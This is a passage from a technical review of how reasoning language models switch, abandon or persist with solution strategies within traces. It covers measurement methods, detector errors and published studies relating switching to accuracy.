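Yeo and colleagues used approach labels on a much larger scale to test whether their training method, which gives extra reinforcement to uncertain steps in successful answers, leads a model to find more strategies. For each of 123 competition problems, they sampled 32 responses from each of seven versions of a small model, the original and six trained in different ways, for a total of 27,552 responses.

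To label the strategies, one model, GPT-6-Luna, first describes each response's approach in a sentence or two. A second model, GPT-6.1-Sol, then sorts the shuffled descriptions for each problem into strategies, without information on which version produced each response or which answers were right.

Yeo and colleagues then computed how many successful strategies a sample of $k$ responses contains on average. If $n_s$ of the 32 responses reach a correct answer by strategy $s$, the expected number is

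$$\mathbb{E}[\text{strategies in } k] = \sum_s \left(1 - \frac{\binom{32-n_s}{k}}{\binom{32}{k}}\right)$$

The fraction is the probability that a random sample of $k$ responses contains no use of strategy $s$. Suppose 32 solutions of the divisibility problem are all correct, and 25 count multiples while 7 count blocks. A random sample of four has a 35% chance (12,650/35,960) of including no solution that counts blocks, and it almost always includes one that counts multiples, so it contains 1.65 strategies on average. A sample of eight contains 1.90 on average.

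Yeo and colleagues calculated each version's share of the successful strategies that all seven versions found between them. With all 32 responses, their method covered 62.2% of these strategies, 10.6 percentage points more than GRPO, a standard training method. Part of this gap could come from accuracy, since a wrong answer contributes no strategy, so they also compared 32 correct answers from each version on the 27 problems where every version could produce that many. Their method averaged 2.42 strategies per problem, against 1.86 for the original model and 1.74 for GRPO. Most of the correct answers to a problem seem to come from about two strategies, at least for this small model.

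As a check on the labels, Claude Opus 5.5 repeated the second stage on the same descriptions. Its groupings and those of GPT-6.1-Sol had a mean Adjusted Rand Index of 0.72. This index compares two groupings by looking at every pair of items. Let $N$ be the number of pairs, $P$ and $Q$ the numbers that the first and second judge put together, and $A$ the number that both put together. Then

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{A - E}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q) - E}, \qquad E = \frac{PQ}{N}$$

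where $E$ is the value of $A$ to expect by chance. Identical groupings score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0.

For example, eight descriptions form 28 pairs. Suppose one judge makes two groups of four, so $P = 12$. The other keeps the first group but splits the second into two groups of two, so $Q = 8$ and $A = 8$. Then $E = 3.43$, and the index is 4.57/6.57, or 0.70. A score close to 0.72 can therefore mean that one judge sees three strategies where the other sees two. This level of agreement is good enough for comparing training methods with the same judge, but it leaves the number of strategies rather uncertain. The check also doesn't test the first stage, because both judges worked from the same descriptions.

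### One label per trace is not enough

A more basic problem for studying switches is that this protocol discards abandoned attempts. If a response tries several approaches, GPT-6-Luna is instructed to "describe only the final approach it commits to". That rule makes sense for Yeo and colleagues' purpose, but it means that the first constructed trace, which starts with blocks and switches to multiples, would get the same label as a trace that counts multiples from the start. Variety in the labels also doesn't show how often a model switches, since a model could switch in every trace and show no variety, or never switch and show plenty.

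Sometimes a single label doesn't fit a trace even when the model never switches strategy. In *Learning How to Cube*, Erata, Kouteili and colleagues (2026) trained a model to help solve logic formulas by choosing which variable to split on, and had a judge sort 388 of its traces by the rule of thumb behind the choice. The judge found an average of about two rules per trace. When two experts each picked the main rule in 50 traces, their kappa was only 0.37, and the judge's agreement with them was slightly higher, at 0.45 and 0.48. Erata and colleagues attribute the low agreement to traces that invoke several rules at once. Such traces may have no single correct strategy label, so a change of label from one passage to the next would be weak evidence of a switch.

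Researchers can also group solutions by the model's internal activity rather than by their text. Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026), in *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic*, had eight open models solve 3,800 problems each. They ran every solution back through the model that wrote it, recorded how strongly each part of the network responded, and used a clustering algorithm to group the recordings.

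The clusters are real but blurred. Goudarzi and colleagues measured their separation with the silhouette, which compares an item's average distance $a$ to its own cluster with its average distance $b$ to the nearest other one:

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

A value near 1 means the clusters are well separated, and one near 0 means items lie on the border between clusters. The averages ranged from 0.12 to 0.32, which is low but always higher than for random groupings of the same sizes. Two judge models found a specific shared approach in 82% and 77% of the clusters, but in only 6% and 11% of the mixed groups assembled for comparison. Clustering the same solutions by their wording mostly grouped them by problem topic rather than by approach.

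Asking for a different approach usually moved a solution to another cluster, but rewording the question also did so in 16% to 30% of cases for seven of the models and in 52% for the eighth. More importantly, each recording is an average over the whole solution, so a trace that spends half its length on blocks and half on multiples would produce a blend of the two that doesn't show where the switch occurred.

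### A table of transitions

Recording switches requires listing the approaches in each trace in order. One way to do this would be to cut each trace at its detected switches, describe each piece separately, and then sort the pieces from all traces of the same problem together, so that a label such as "blocks" means the same thing in every trace. Returning to an earlier method only to check the answer should not count as a switch.

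Here are invented lists for the same 32 solutions of the divisibility problem. They add a third strategy, which is to list the numbers one by one.

| Approaches in order | Traces |
|---|---|
| multiples | 17 |
| blocks | 5 |
| blocks, multiples | 5 |
| listing, multiples | 2 |
| multiples, blocks | 1 |
| listing, blocks | 1 |
| listing, blocks, multiples | 1 |

Adding up the moves gives a table of transitions:

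| From | To multiples | To blocks | To listing | Stays until the answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listing | 2 | 2 | – | 0 | 4 |
| Blocks | 6 | – | 0 | 7 | 13 |
| Multiples | – | 1 | 0 | 25 | 26 |

The 32 traces contain 11 switches, an average of 0.34 per trace, and 10 traces (31%) have at least one. As before, 25 traces end with the count of multiples and 7 with the block count. The table also shows that the model abandoned the block count in 6 of 13 cases and the count of multiples in only 1 of 26. It abandoned listing every time, so labels for the final approach alone would not show that it had tried listing.

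With so few traces, these rates are rough. The standard error of a share $p$ among $n$ independent traces is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 10 traces out of 32, the standard error is 8 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be from 15% to 47%. For the 6 of 13 cases in which the model left the block count, the range is about 19% to 73%. Measuring rare switches takes far more data. If the true share is 6%, there is a 14% chance that 32 traces contain no switch.

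Traces for the same question resemble one another, so each additional trace adds less information than an independent one would. For example, if the correlation between two traces for the same question is 0.2, then 123 questions with 32 traces each (3,936 traces in total) give about as much information about questions in general as 547 independent traces.

### What detector errors do to the count

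Detector errors can distort the measured switch rate. Suppose that 6% of traces contain a switch, and that a detector finds 80% of those but also flags 3% of the traces without one. Among 10,000 traces, it will correctly flag 480 of the 600 with a switch and wrongly flag 282 of the other 9,400. The measured rate is then 7.6% instead of 6%, and 37% of the flags are false because the 3% error rate applies to so many traces.

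If both error rates are known, the true rate can be recovered:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{measured rate} - \text{false positive rate}}{\text{sensitivity} - \text{false positive rate}} = \frac{0.0762 - 0.03}{0.80 - 0.03} = 0.06$$

The false positive rate is also an estimate. If a researcher confirms by hand that 100 traces contain no switch, and the detector flagged 3 of them, the real false positive rate could be anywhere from under 1% to over 8%. At 8%, false flags alone would explain the whole measured switch rate.

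False flags also make differences in accuracy look smaller than they are. If traces with a switch were correct 20 percentage points less often than traces without one, the gap between flagged and unflagged traces would be only about 12 points, because over a third of the flagged traces contain no switch.

Detection errors are a bigger problem when they depend on trace length. A detector that makes one false flag per 100,000 tokens will wrongly flag about 2% of 2,000-token traces and nearly 10% of 10,000-token ones. Feng and colleagues found that the longer traces for a question tend to be the wrong ones, so this detector would make switching look harmful even when comparing traces for the same question. Hand-checked samples should therefore include both correct and incorrect traces at short and long lengths.

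## How often do models switch, and are the traces that switch more often right?

Published figures range from a switch in one trace out of sixteen to about a hundred switches in a single trace. The studies used different models, allowed traces of very different lengths and counted different events. Their accuracy results agree better. Traces with a switch are usually right less often than traces without one, even for the same question, although this does not show that switching caused the errors.

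### Rare shifts in short traces

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro report the lowest rate from the largest sample, with shifts in 6.31% of just over a million traces. Their detector requires both a cue word and a judge's confirmation. The traces came from three small models that they were training by reinforcement learning: Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. All three attempted MATH-500, a standard set of 500 mathematics problems. The smallest also attempted cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour puzzles, in which the player slides vehicles around a grid to let one car out.

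About 70% of the shifts came from Rush Hour puzzles, where 14.3% of traces had a shift. Without these puzzles, the overall rate would be about 2.8%.

Shifts did not become more common as training went on, and temperature had no consistent effect. On mathematics, the smallest model shifted in 1.9% of traces at temperatures 0 and 0.05, 4.7% at 0.3, and 2.2% at 0.7.

The set-up probably kept the count low. The mathematics prompt limited the model to 750 tokens, which left little room for a second method. The instructions to the judge also ended with "Be conservative; these events are rare", which may have made it less likely to confirm doubtful cases.

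d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also looked for "aha moments" in a stricter sense. The model had to do badly on a problem at every earlier checkpoint (a saved version from training) and rarely shift on it. At the current checkpoint, its traces with a shift then had to be right more often than its traces overall. In mathematics, at most 0.57% of the combinations of problem and checkpoint qualified under the thresholds they ranked best.

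### Frequent switch words in long traces

At the other extreme, Wang and colleagues counted switch words in the traces of three large open-weight models on their 2026 benchmark of mostly unsolved mathematics problems. The problems range from level 0, which people have already solved, to level 3, where a solution would be a major breakthrough. The table gives switch words per 1,000 tokens, and the last column gives the overall rate per 30,000 tokens.

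| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Overall | In 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.16 | 1.28 | 1.39 | 1.81 | 1.37 | 41 |
| GLM 5.1 | 1.04 | 1.37 | 1.69 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 49 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1.45 | 1.55 | 1.86 | 3.41 | 1.84 | 55 |

The models' outputs actually averaged about 60,000 tokens, so a typical one would contain 85 to 108 of these words.

Most of the keyword hits are probably not changes of method, because Wang and colleagues used Feng and colleagues' keyword list, which is too broad for counting switches. If one hit in ten marked a real change of method, a trace of 30,000 tokens would contain four to six changes. The hits don't come from models stuck in a loop, since a test for repeated passages found loops in no more than 1% of any model's responses.

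All three models used switch words at a higher rate on harder problems. The total per trace also rises, so the increase is not just an effect of dividing by length. For GLM 5.1, multiplying the rate by the average output length gives about 58 switch words per trace at level 0 and 178 at level 3.

Wang and colleagues also report that weaker models switch more. Kimi K2.6 had the highest overall switching rate and solved one of the ten level 0 problems, GLM 5.1 solved two, and DeepSeek V4 Pro had the lowest rate and solved three. With only three models, this order would come up by chance one time in six. The order also doesn't hold at level 0, where GLM 5.1 had the lowest rate.

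Trace length explains much of the difference between these counts and the 6.31%. At the rates in the table, a 750-token trace would contain only one switch word or slightly more. If a judge confirmed one in ten of those words as a shift, 10% to 14% of these traces would have a shift, which is not far from what d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found. The one-in-ten rate is a guess, and small models may also use fewer switch words.

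### Many proposals of the same answer

A model can write "wait" many times without changing its answer. In *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) looked for answer proposals, which are sentences where the model states a candidate answer and could plausibly stop. They collected over 9,000 traces from three 32-billion-parameter models on five sets of questions, ranging from school word problems to graduate-level science.

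| Model | Traces with one unique answer | Proposals in those traces | Proposals in all traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 84.4% | 8.6 | 10.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 89.3% | 6.0 | 6.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 87.6% | 4.7 | 5.7 |

On average, about 87% of traces contained a single answer, while the average trace had about eight proposals. The models repeated themselves even on the easy school word problems in GSM8K, where traces with a single answer contained between six and nine proposals.

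The word right after a proposed answer was "Wait", "But", "Alternatively" or similar 52% to 62% of the time if another proposal followed later in the trace, and less than 2% of the time if none did. So each trace contained roughly three to six such words right after a stated answer. Many of these must introduce a check rather than a new attempt.

However, a model can use more than one method in a trace that contains only one answer. In both constructed traces for the divisibility problem, the model switches from blocks to multiples but proposes only one answer (401 in the first, 467 in the second). Cheng and colleagues also kept only the traces that reached an answer within 32,768 tokens, so they may have excluded some of those in which the model tried the most approaches.

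*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* forces the model to answer after each step, which gives another measure. For Qwen3-4B, the forced answer changed on only 32% of questions on average, but the rate varied widely between tasks. With brief flips filtered out, the answer changed on 1% of questions about which software tool to use, 33% of multiple-choice questions, 37% of search queries and 77% of mathematics problems with numeric answers. On the 2026 AIME, the figure was 73%.

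The high figures for mathematics may reflect the model working out a solution rather than repeatedly abandoning one it had reached. The first forced answer comes before any reasoning, so on a hard problem it is a guess. This would explain why forced answers changed on most AIME problems, while 86% to 96% of Cheng and colleagues' AIME traces proposed a single answer. In both studies, models wrote a lot after settling on an answer. Qwen3-4B produced an average of 760 more tokens after its forced answer last changed.

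### Accuracy with and without a shift

An early paper, *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025), reported that models switched 418% more in wrong answers than in right ones, or about five times as much. This comparison doesn't separate any effect of switching from the effects of trace length and problem difficulty.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared traces with and without a shift, and also ran their detector on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o:

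| Model | Task | Traces with a shift | Right, without a shift | Right, with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Crosswords | 1.22% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Mathematics | 2.65% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Rush Hour | 14.32% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 1.50% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Mathematics | 5.04% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| GPT-4o | Mathematics | 2.51% | 65.8% | 33.8% |
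| DeepSeek-R1 | Mathematics | 4.96% | 54.3% | 20.4% |

In mathematics, traces with a shift were right much less often for all five models. Only the crosswords show the opposite.

For the smallest model, they also pooled the three tasks and found that 2.57% of traces with a shift were right, against 16.44% of those without. This comparison is misleading because the model almost never solved a Rush Hour puzzle, with or without a shift, and Rush Hour makes up 83% of the traces with a shift but only 41% of those without. Even if shifts had not affected accuracy within any task, the pooled figures would have been about 5% and 16%.

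Without Rush Hour, about 15% of traces with a shift are right, compared with about 28% of traces without one. The gap shrinks only from 14 percentage points to 13, but the ratio between the two rates falls from about six to about two. This 13-point gap comes almost entirely from the mathematics problems.

### Two rates for DeepSeek-R1

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro give two very different shift rates for DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics. Their main table has 4.96%, but in the text they put the rate between 0.00% and 0.25%, depending on the temperature.

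The higher rate is almost certainly the right one for these traces. The paper cites an appendix table for the lower range, but that table lists between 188 and 207 shifts per 4,000 traces at each of five temperatures, or 4.7% to 5.2%. The average for the four lower temperatures is 4.96%, exactly as in the main table. The lower range is probably left over from an earlier draft. The appendix also describes R1's Rush Hour results as not yet available, although the table includes them.

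One of their robustness checks doesn't match the main results either. At temperature 0.7, the judge's shift rate for the smallest model on mathematics is 0.3% in the check but 2.2% in the main analysis. Traces with a shift are right less often in both, so the direction of the result doesn't depend on which rate is correct, but the exact rates deserve some caution.

Even 4.96% may be far below R1's usual switching rate, because the prompt set a 750-token limit, which leaves a model that normally writes thousands of tokens little chance to change methods. That limit and strict answer matching are also the likely reasons R1 got only about half of these problems right, whereas DeepSeek reported 97.3% on the same set.

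### Comparing attempts at the same problem

To allow for difficulty, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro fitted a model in which each problem has its own baseline, known as a fixed effect:

$$\Pr(\text{trace } i \text{ of problem } q \text{ is right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha_q + \beta s_{qi} + \gamma T_{qi})}}$$

Here $\alpha_q$ is how easy problem $q$ is for the model, $s_{qi}$ is 1 if the trace has a shift and 0 otherwise, and $T_{qi}$ is the temperature. They then converted $\beta$ into an average change in the chance of a right answer. The table shows this adjusted gap next to the raw one, in percentage points.

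| Model | Task | Raw gap | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Crosswords | +10.5 | +3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Mathematics | −18.4 | −8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Rush Hour | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | −37.9 | −8.3 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Mathematics | −17.6 | −5.3 |

In mathematics, the adjusted gap is less than half the raw gap for all three models, and less than a quarter for Qwen2.5-7B. Much of the raw gap therefore seems to come from models shifting more on problems they tend to get wrong. The adjusted gap is still negative and statistically significant. For the two larger models, it is also negative at each of the four temperatures, ranging from −4.0 to −8.4 points.

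The adjusted gaps average over all problems, including those that a model nearly always or never solves. The predicted chance of success can hardly change on those problems, so the gap is probably larger on problems of medium difficulty.

The crossword result is weak evidence that shifts help. After the adjustment, the difference in accuracy is small enough to be chance (p = 0.26). Before it, traces with a shift were right 28 points more often at temperature 0 but 5 points less often at temperature 0.7. Only 197 traces had a shift at temperature 0, and these may amount to only about 25 different traces, because the eight samples for each clue should be nearly identical at that temperature. GPT-4o, which solved far more of the clues, was right less often in traces with a shift at all five temperatures.

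Feng and colleagues reached a similar result with a different measure and mostly larger models. They correlated the Failed-Step Fraction (the share of steps in abandoned branches) with correctness among traces for the same question. The correlation was negative and statistically significant for all ten models, in both mathematics and science. A mixed-effects statistical model gave matching results.

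Trace length and the share of text spent on review were less consistent predictors. For most models, longer traces and traces with more review were right less often than other traces for the same question. In mathematics, however, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces with more review were right more often. All three correlations were most consistent on the harder mathematics questions, perhaps because a model can solve an easy question despite a detour.

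With 2,000 traces, even a correlation of 0.05 would be statistically significant, so significance alone doesn't show that these correlations are strong. A selection test gives better evidence of their strength. Feng and colleagues sampled 64 traces per problem and chose the one with the lowest Failed-Step Fraction. This raised accuracy on the 2025 AIME by up to 10%, more than choosing by length or by the share of review. Abandoned work is therefore a useful sign that a trace may be wrong, although the fraction doesn't count switches.

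### What the correlations cannot show

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro conclude that shifts are "generally harmful to accuracy". Their data support a weaker claim, that shifts and errors tend to occur together. Even among traces for the same question, a bad first idea can lead to both.

Suppose a model produces 1,000 traces for one question, and half of them start with a good idea. These numbers are invented:

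| Start | Switched | Right among those | Did not switch | Right among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good idea | 50 | 45 (90%) | 450 | 405 (90%) |
| Bad idea | 300 | 90 (30%) | 200 | 20 (10%) |
| Together | 350 | 135 (39%) | 650 | 425 (65%) |

Here switching triples the chance of success after a bad start and makes no difference after a good one. But most traces with a switch started badly, so overall they are right far less often than traces without one, which makes switching look harmful if you see only the bottom row.

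One result from d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro fits this explanation. They measured the model's uncertainty in each trace by averaging the entropy of its next-token probabilities, which is high when many tokens are about equally likely. Among the most uncertain fifth of the smallest model's mathematics traces, those with a shift were right 7 percentage points less often than those without one. In the other four-fifths, the gap was 23 points. After adjusting for the problem, the gap among the uncertain traces was no longer statistically significant. We would expect a smaller gap there if uncertain traces often went wrong with or without a shift. But the average covers the whole response, including the part after the shift, so it can't show whether the model was already uncertain when it shifted.

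Feng and colleagues' selection test has the same limitation as the correlations, although they present it as evidence of causation. Choosing a trace with little abandoned work doesn't change the trace, and it may just pick out the attempts that started well. Their experiments on deleting failed branches are better evidence because they change the text the model continues from.

To measure the effect of switching itself, researchers would need to stop a trace partway and continue it many times from that point, with a switch in only some of the continuations. The quality of the start would then be the same for all of them.

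## Do models give up workable approaches too soon?

If switching lowers accuracy, the reason may be that models abandon approaches that would have worked. Wang and colleagues proposed this explanation in January 2025 and called the habit *underthinking*. Their main evidence is that wrong responses usually contain an early idea that could have led to the right answer. Later work, on puzzles where a program can check whether an abandoned attempt would have worked, suggests that leaving workable attempts uses up a lot of text but has little effect on the answer. Models also make the opposite mistake of staying with a wrong idea long after they begin to question it.

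### The underthinking claim

Wang and colleagues wanted to know why wrong responses contain so many switches. The model may be underthinking, meaning that it finds a good approach but doesn't stick with it, or it may not understand the problem and try one bad approach after another.

To tell these apart, they ran their two judge models on every thought in the wrong responses. If a judge found a thought promising, it had to continue that line of thinking to the end. As before, the judges were given the correct answer, and a thought counted as correct if at least one judge was fully confident in it.

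By this test, over 70% of wrong responses contained at least one correct thought. The first few thoughts were often correct, but the model dropped them without working them out.

This figure may be too high, because each extra thought gives the judges another chance to pass an incorrect one. In the validation on final thoughts, they recognized 82.9% of correct thoughts and 81.8% of incorrect ones, so they passed about 18% of the incorrect ones. If their errors were independent, a response with six incorrect thoughts would have a 70% chance of containing at least one that passed (1 − 0.818⁶ ≈ 0.70). Many wrong responses probably have more than six thoughts, since QwQ-32B-Preview used an average of 16 switch words per response on the 2024 AIME. The judges' errors on the same problem are probably related, which would lower that chance, but false positives could still account for a good part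 of the reported figure.

Wang and colleagues also defined an underthinking score, which measures how much of a wrong response comes after its first correct thought:

$$U = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n}\frac{F_r}{L_r}$$

Here $n$ is the number of wrong responses, $L_r$ is the length of response $r$ in tokens, and $F_r$ is the number of tokens up to the end of its first correct thought. If a response has no correct thought, $F_r$ equals $L_r$, so the response adds nothing to the score.

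Their worked example is the response with 25 lines of reasoning. The problem involves two equations that look like ellipses, and the model first thinks of setting the two expressions equal, which is a valid start. This thought ends after 411 of the 7,681 tokens, so the score is 1 − 411/7681 = 0.946. The model spends the other 7,270 tokens on further ideas and finally guesses.

A better model doesn't always get a better score. On the 2024 AIME, DeepSeek-R1 scored 37.0% and QwQ-32B-Preview scored 65.0% (lower is better), but on the hardest MATH-500 problems R1 did worse, with 65.4% against QwQ's 58.2%. R1's AIME score is based on only eight responses, because it got 22 of the 30 problems right and only wrong responses count. The score also treats everything after the first correct thought as wasted, so a response can still score close to 100% if the model later returns to its good idea and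 makes an arithmetic slip.

### Could the model have finished the thought?

A thought can be viable even if the model that wrote it could not have finished it. The judges had the correct answer, which makes it much easier to see where a half-finished idea is going. One of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, is also a better solver than QwQ-32B-Preview, with 61.4% against 38.3% on the 2024 AIME. (DeepSeek-R1 itself, at 73.8%, is better than this judge.)

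An early thought also has an advantage if it only restates the problem and sets up some equations, because it comes before anything has been ruled out and a good solver can nearly always continue from it. In the divisibility problem, "the pattern repeats every 15 numbers" would probably pass, although almost all of the work remains.

A fairer test makes the original model continue. *SteadyThought* (2026) does this by adjusting token scores at a switch to force the model to follow its previous thought until it reaches an answer. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) instead samples several new continuations from the last valid step before a trace goes wrong. Some failures persist in every continuation, but in other cases at least one reaches the right answer, so the model could have succeeded from that step.

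But one success among many attempts is a low bar for calling an approach viable. If a model has a 10% chance of finishing an approach, it will succeed at least once in 16 tries about 81% of the time, yet switching to an approach with a 30% chance would still be a good decision. Whether a switch was premature therefore depends on the alternatives, which none of these tests measures.

### Short thoughts on hard problems

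In *SmartSwitch*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured underthinking by length alone. They split traces into thoughts and counted those shorter than a threshold, usually 100 tokens. All six open models they tested produced such thoughts, and QwQ-32B produced the most. On MATH-500, the count rose steadily with problem difficulty and was higher in wrong answers than in right ones.

This shows that models quickly drop more ideas on hard problems, but not that those ideas were worth pursuing. Dropping an approach after 60 tokens saves work if the approach fails. The measure is also a count, not a share, so it can rise on hard problems because their traces are longer and have more room for short thoughts. When Zhang and colleagues told a small model to persist at every switch, its accuracy on the 2025 AIME went from 20.0% to 18.9%. Accuracy ought to have risen if most of the abandoned ideas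 were worth pursuing.

One example from Zhang and colleagues looks like a good idea given up too soon. The problem is about the circle through the midpoints of a triangle's sides, known as the nine-point circle. QwQ-32B mentions this circle's properties in its first thought, then switches to coordinates. After 126 thoughts and 31,812 tokens, it answers 180, but the correct answer is 336. When a program interrupted the model at the first switch and again later, each time telling it to look deeper into the idea, it reached 336. The model could evidently finish what it had started, at least when prompted, but this is one example that Zhang and colleagues chose to illustrate their method.

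### When a program can check the abandoned branch

Li and colleagues used puzzles for which their system, ARBOR, can compute whether a branch was still viable, so they did not need judges. They analyzed 11,718 traces from Qwen3-8B and found that the model abandoned at least one viable branch in 47% of them. They then asked whether these traces were more likely to end in a wrong answer.

Li and colleagues found an odds ratio of 1.07, meaning the odds of a wrong answer were 1.07 times as high in traces with an abandonment as in traces without one. If the probability of a wrong answer is $p$, its odds are $p/(1-p)$, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25. Multiplying those odds by 1.07 would raise the probability to about 21%.

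The table gives this ratio for four kinds of event, along with the median length of the detour as a share of the trace. For an abandoned branch, the detour is everything the model writes after leaving the branch until it returns, or until the end of the trace if it never does.

| What the model did | Median detour | Odds ratio for a wrong answer (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Left a viable branch | 20.8% | 1.07 (0.95 to 1.20) |
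| Dropped an achievable subgoal | 46.7% | 1.24 (1.03 to 1.46) |
| Rejected a viable branch for a false reason | 37.5% | 0.87 (0.76 to 0.99) |
| Started another attempt after a correct solution | 0.7% | 0.08 (0.07 to 0.10) |

So leaving a viable branch mainly makes the trace longer. Rejecting one does more harm, because the model rarely returns to a branch it has declared impossible. The median detour after an abandonment was 14.6% of the trace in correct traces and 33.0% in incorrect ones. Detours can include useful work, because if a model leaves a workable branch and solves the puzzle another way, all the text of the successful solution counts as part of the detour.

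The ratio of 1.07 combines puzzles with different results. Traces with an abandonment were less often wrong on the 24 Game but more often wrong on PlanBench, and there was no clear difference on ZebraLogic. In the 24 Game a model can quickly try another combination of numbers, while a plan in PlanBench is a long chain of steps, so an abandoned branch may be harder to make up for. Among traces for the same problem, the overall ratio was 0.83 (interval 0.69 to 1.02), so there is still no sign that abandonment makes a wrong answer more likely.

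Li and colleagues compared traces of equal length and excluded those that hit the token limit, which could hide some of the harm from leaving a good branch. If leaving a good branch makes a trace longer, and longer traces fail more often, the comparison misses that part of the harm. This matters most on ZebraLogic, where 27% of Qwen3-8B's traces ran out of tokens and very few finished with a wrong answer.

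On the same puzzles, Qwen3 models with 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters abandoned viable branches at about the same rate per step. However, false rejections were rarer in the 8-billion-parameter model than in the 1.7-billion-parameter one.

### Do these findings conflict?

The findings conflict less than they seem to, because Wang and colleagues looked for abandoned viable approaches only in wrong responses. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers and 400 right ones, and abandons a viable approach in 70 of the wrong responses and 280 of the right ones. The rate is 70% in both groups, so the odds ratio is 1. We can't conclude from the 70% figure that abandoning viable approaches leads to errors unless we also know how often it happens in right responses.

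Li and colleagues make that comparison, but for a small model on puzzles with a limited number of possible moves. A model that drops a good combination in the 24 Game may find it again a few steps later, or find another that works. On an olympiad problem, the model may be able to find only one workable idea, and it may never return to that idea after dropping it. Underthinking could therefore cause wrong answers in hard mathematics even if it mostly wastes text on puzzles. Comparing right and wrong responses would settle this for mathematics, but the comparison is harder to make there because no program can compute which ideas were viable.

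### Leaving a finished answer

Sometimes a model finds a complete correct solution and still fails, either by ending with a wrong answer or by running out of tokens. Li and colleagues found such a solution in 17.3% of failing traces on ZebraLogic, 30.8% on the 24 Game and 14.8% on PlanBench. In the failing 24 Game traces, the model wrote 64% of its text after the correct solution appeared.

In 62% of these 24 Game traces, but only 24% of such traces across all three puzzles, ARBOR found a step where the model began a new attempt when it already had the correct solution. In others, the model may have written down the solution without recognizing it as the answer, rather than knowingly looking for something better.

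Continuing after a correct answer is usually harmless. The odds ratio of 0.08 in the table is so low mainly because a model has to find a correct solution before it can leave one, and most traces that find one still end correctly. Similarly, *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) reports that when a model with 1.5 billion parameters continued from 90 points where it would have answered correctly if stopped, 94.4% of the continuations also ended with the right answer. The losses that Li and colleagues found are a large share of failures but a small share of all the traces that reach a correct solution.

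### Staying too long

A model can also fail because it never leaves its first idea. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, tested how much the final answer depends on the first step, which they define as everything before the first "Alternatively". They stopped traces at that point, had the model answer, and compared this early answer with the final one. For a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, final accuracy was 40% lower on average when the early answer was wrong. The correlation between early and final correctness was 0.60.

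This is a strong link, but it doesn't show that the model was stuck. An early answer can be wrong because the first approach is bad or because the model hasn't finished it. If the early answer is right, the model has already solved the problem and only has to keep that answer.

In another experiment, Liao and colleagues took a correct written solution, removed the sentences that stated the answer, and used the rest as the first step of a new trace, followed by "Alternatively". In a second version, they also changed the correct number by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared. The 7-billion-parameter model was right 94.8% of the time with the correct text and 28.5% with the altered text. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell from 71.4% to 37.0%.

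The 66-point drop is misleading because the correct text nearly reveals the solution. According to Zhang and colleagues' figures, the 7-billion-parameter model gets about 43% on the same two AIME exams without any help, so the altered text probably does lower accuracy, but by far less than 66 points. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) uses a better baseline, comparing a model that starts from an unhelpful thought with the same model left alone. On Liao and colleagues' benchmark of faulty first steps, the accuracy of eight open models fell by at most 11.4%.

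A model seems to recover from a wrong idea much more easily when its own correct work is already in the text. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* also describes an experiment that inserted a wrong answer, but in the middle of a trace that had already reached the right one. The insertion was a false statement that the model had made an error, with a wrong number given as the correction. The model was correct only 32.2% of the time if forced to answer right after the insertion, but 93.6% of the time if allowed to continue, almost as often as without the insertion.

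A wrong answer can also persist when no earlier text contains it. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) compares the answer a model gives without reasoning with its answer after a full trace. When the answer without reasoning was wrong, the full trace often led to the same wrong answer. The model may have the same misconception both times, in which case a longer trace only lets it justify the mistake at greater length.

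The most detailed evidence that models stay with an approach too long comes from visual puzzles. In *TuringSpace*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) had models solve spatial puzzles on a web page by clicking and dragging. They examined 293 failed attempts by three open-weight models, Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen3.8-27B, and traced each failure to one decisive wrong belief, such as a misreading of the picture. In 68% of the attempts, this belief appeared within the first two steps.

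The models questioned their mistaken belief in 89.4% of the attempts but gave it up in only 7.5%. In 58 attempts the model worked out the correct solution, but in 36 of those it went back to its original mistake. In one puzzle about where a falling block will land, the model computed the right cell and stated it as its conclusion, but then submitted the cell it had chosen first, citing uncertainty about how far the block would fall. In 74% of the attempts, the models supported their wrong beliefs with a detail that was not in the screenshot.

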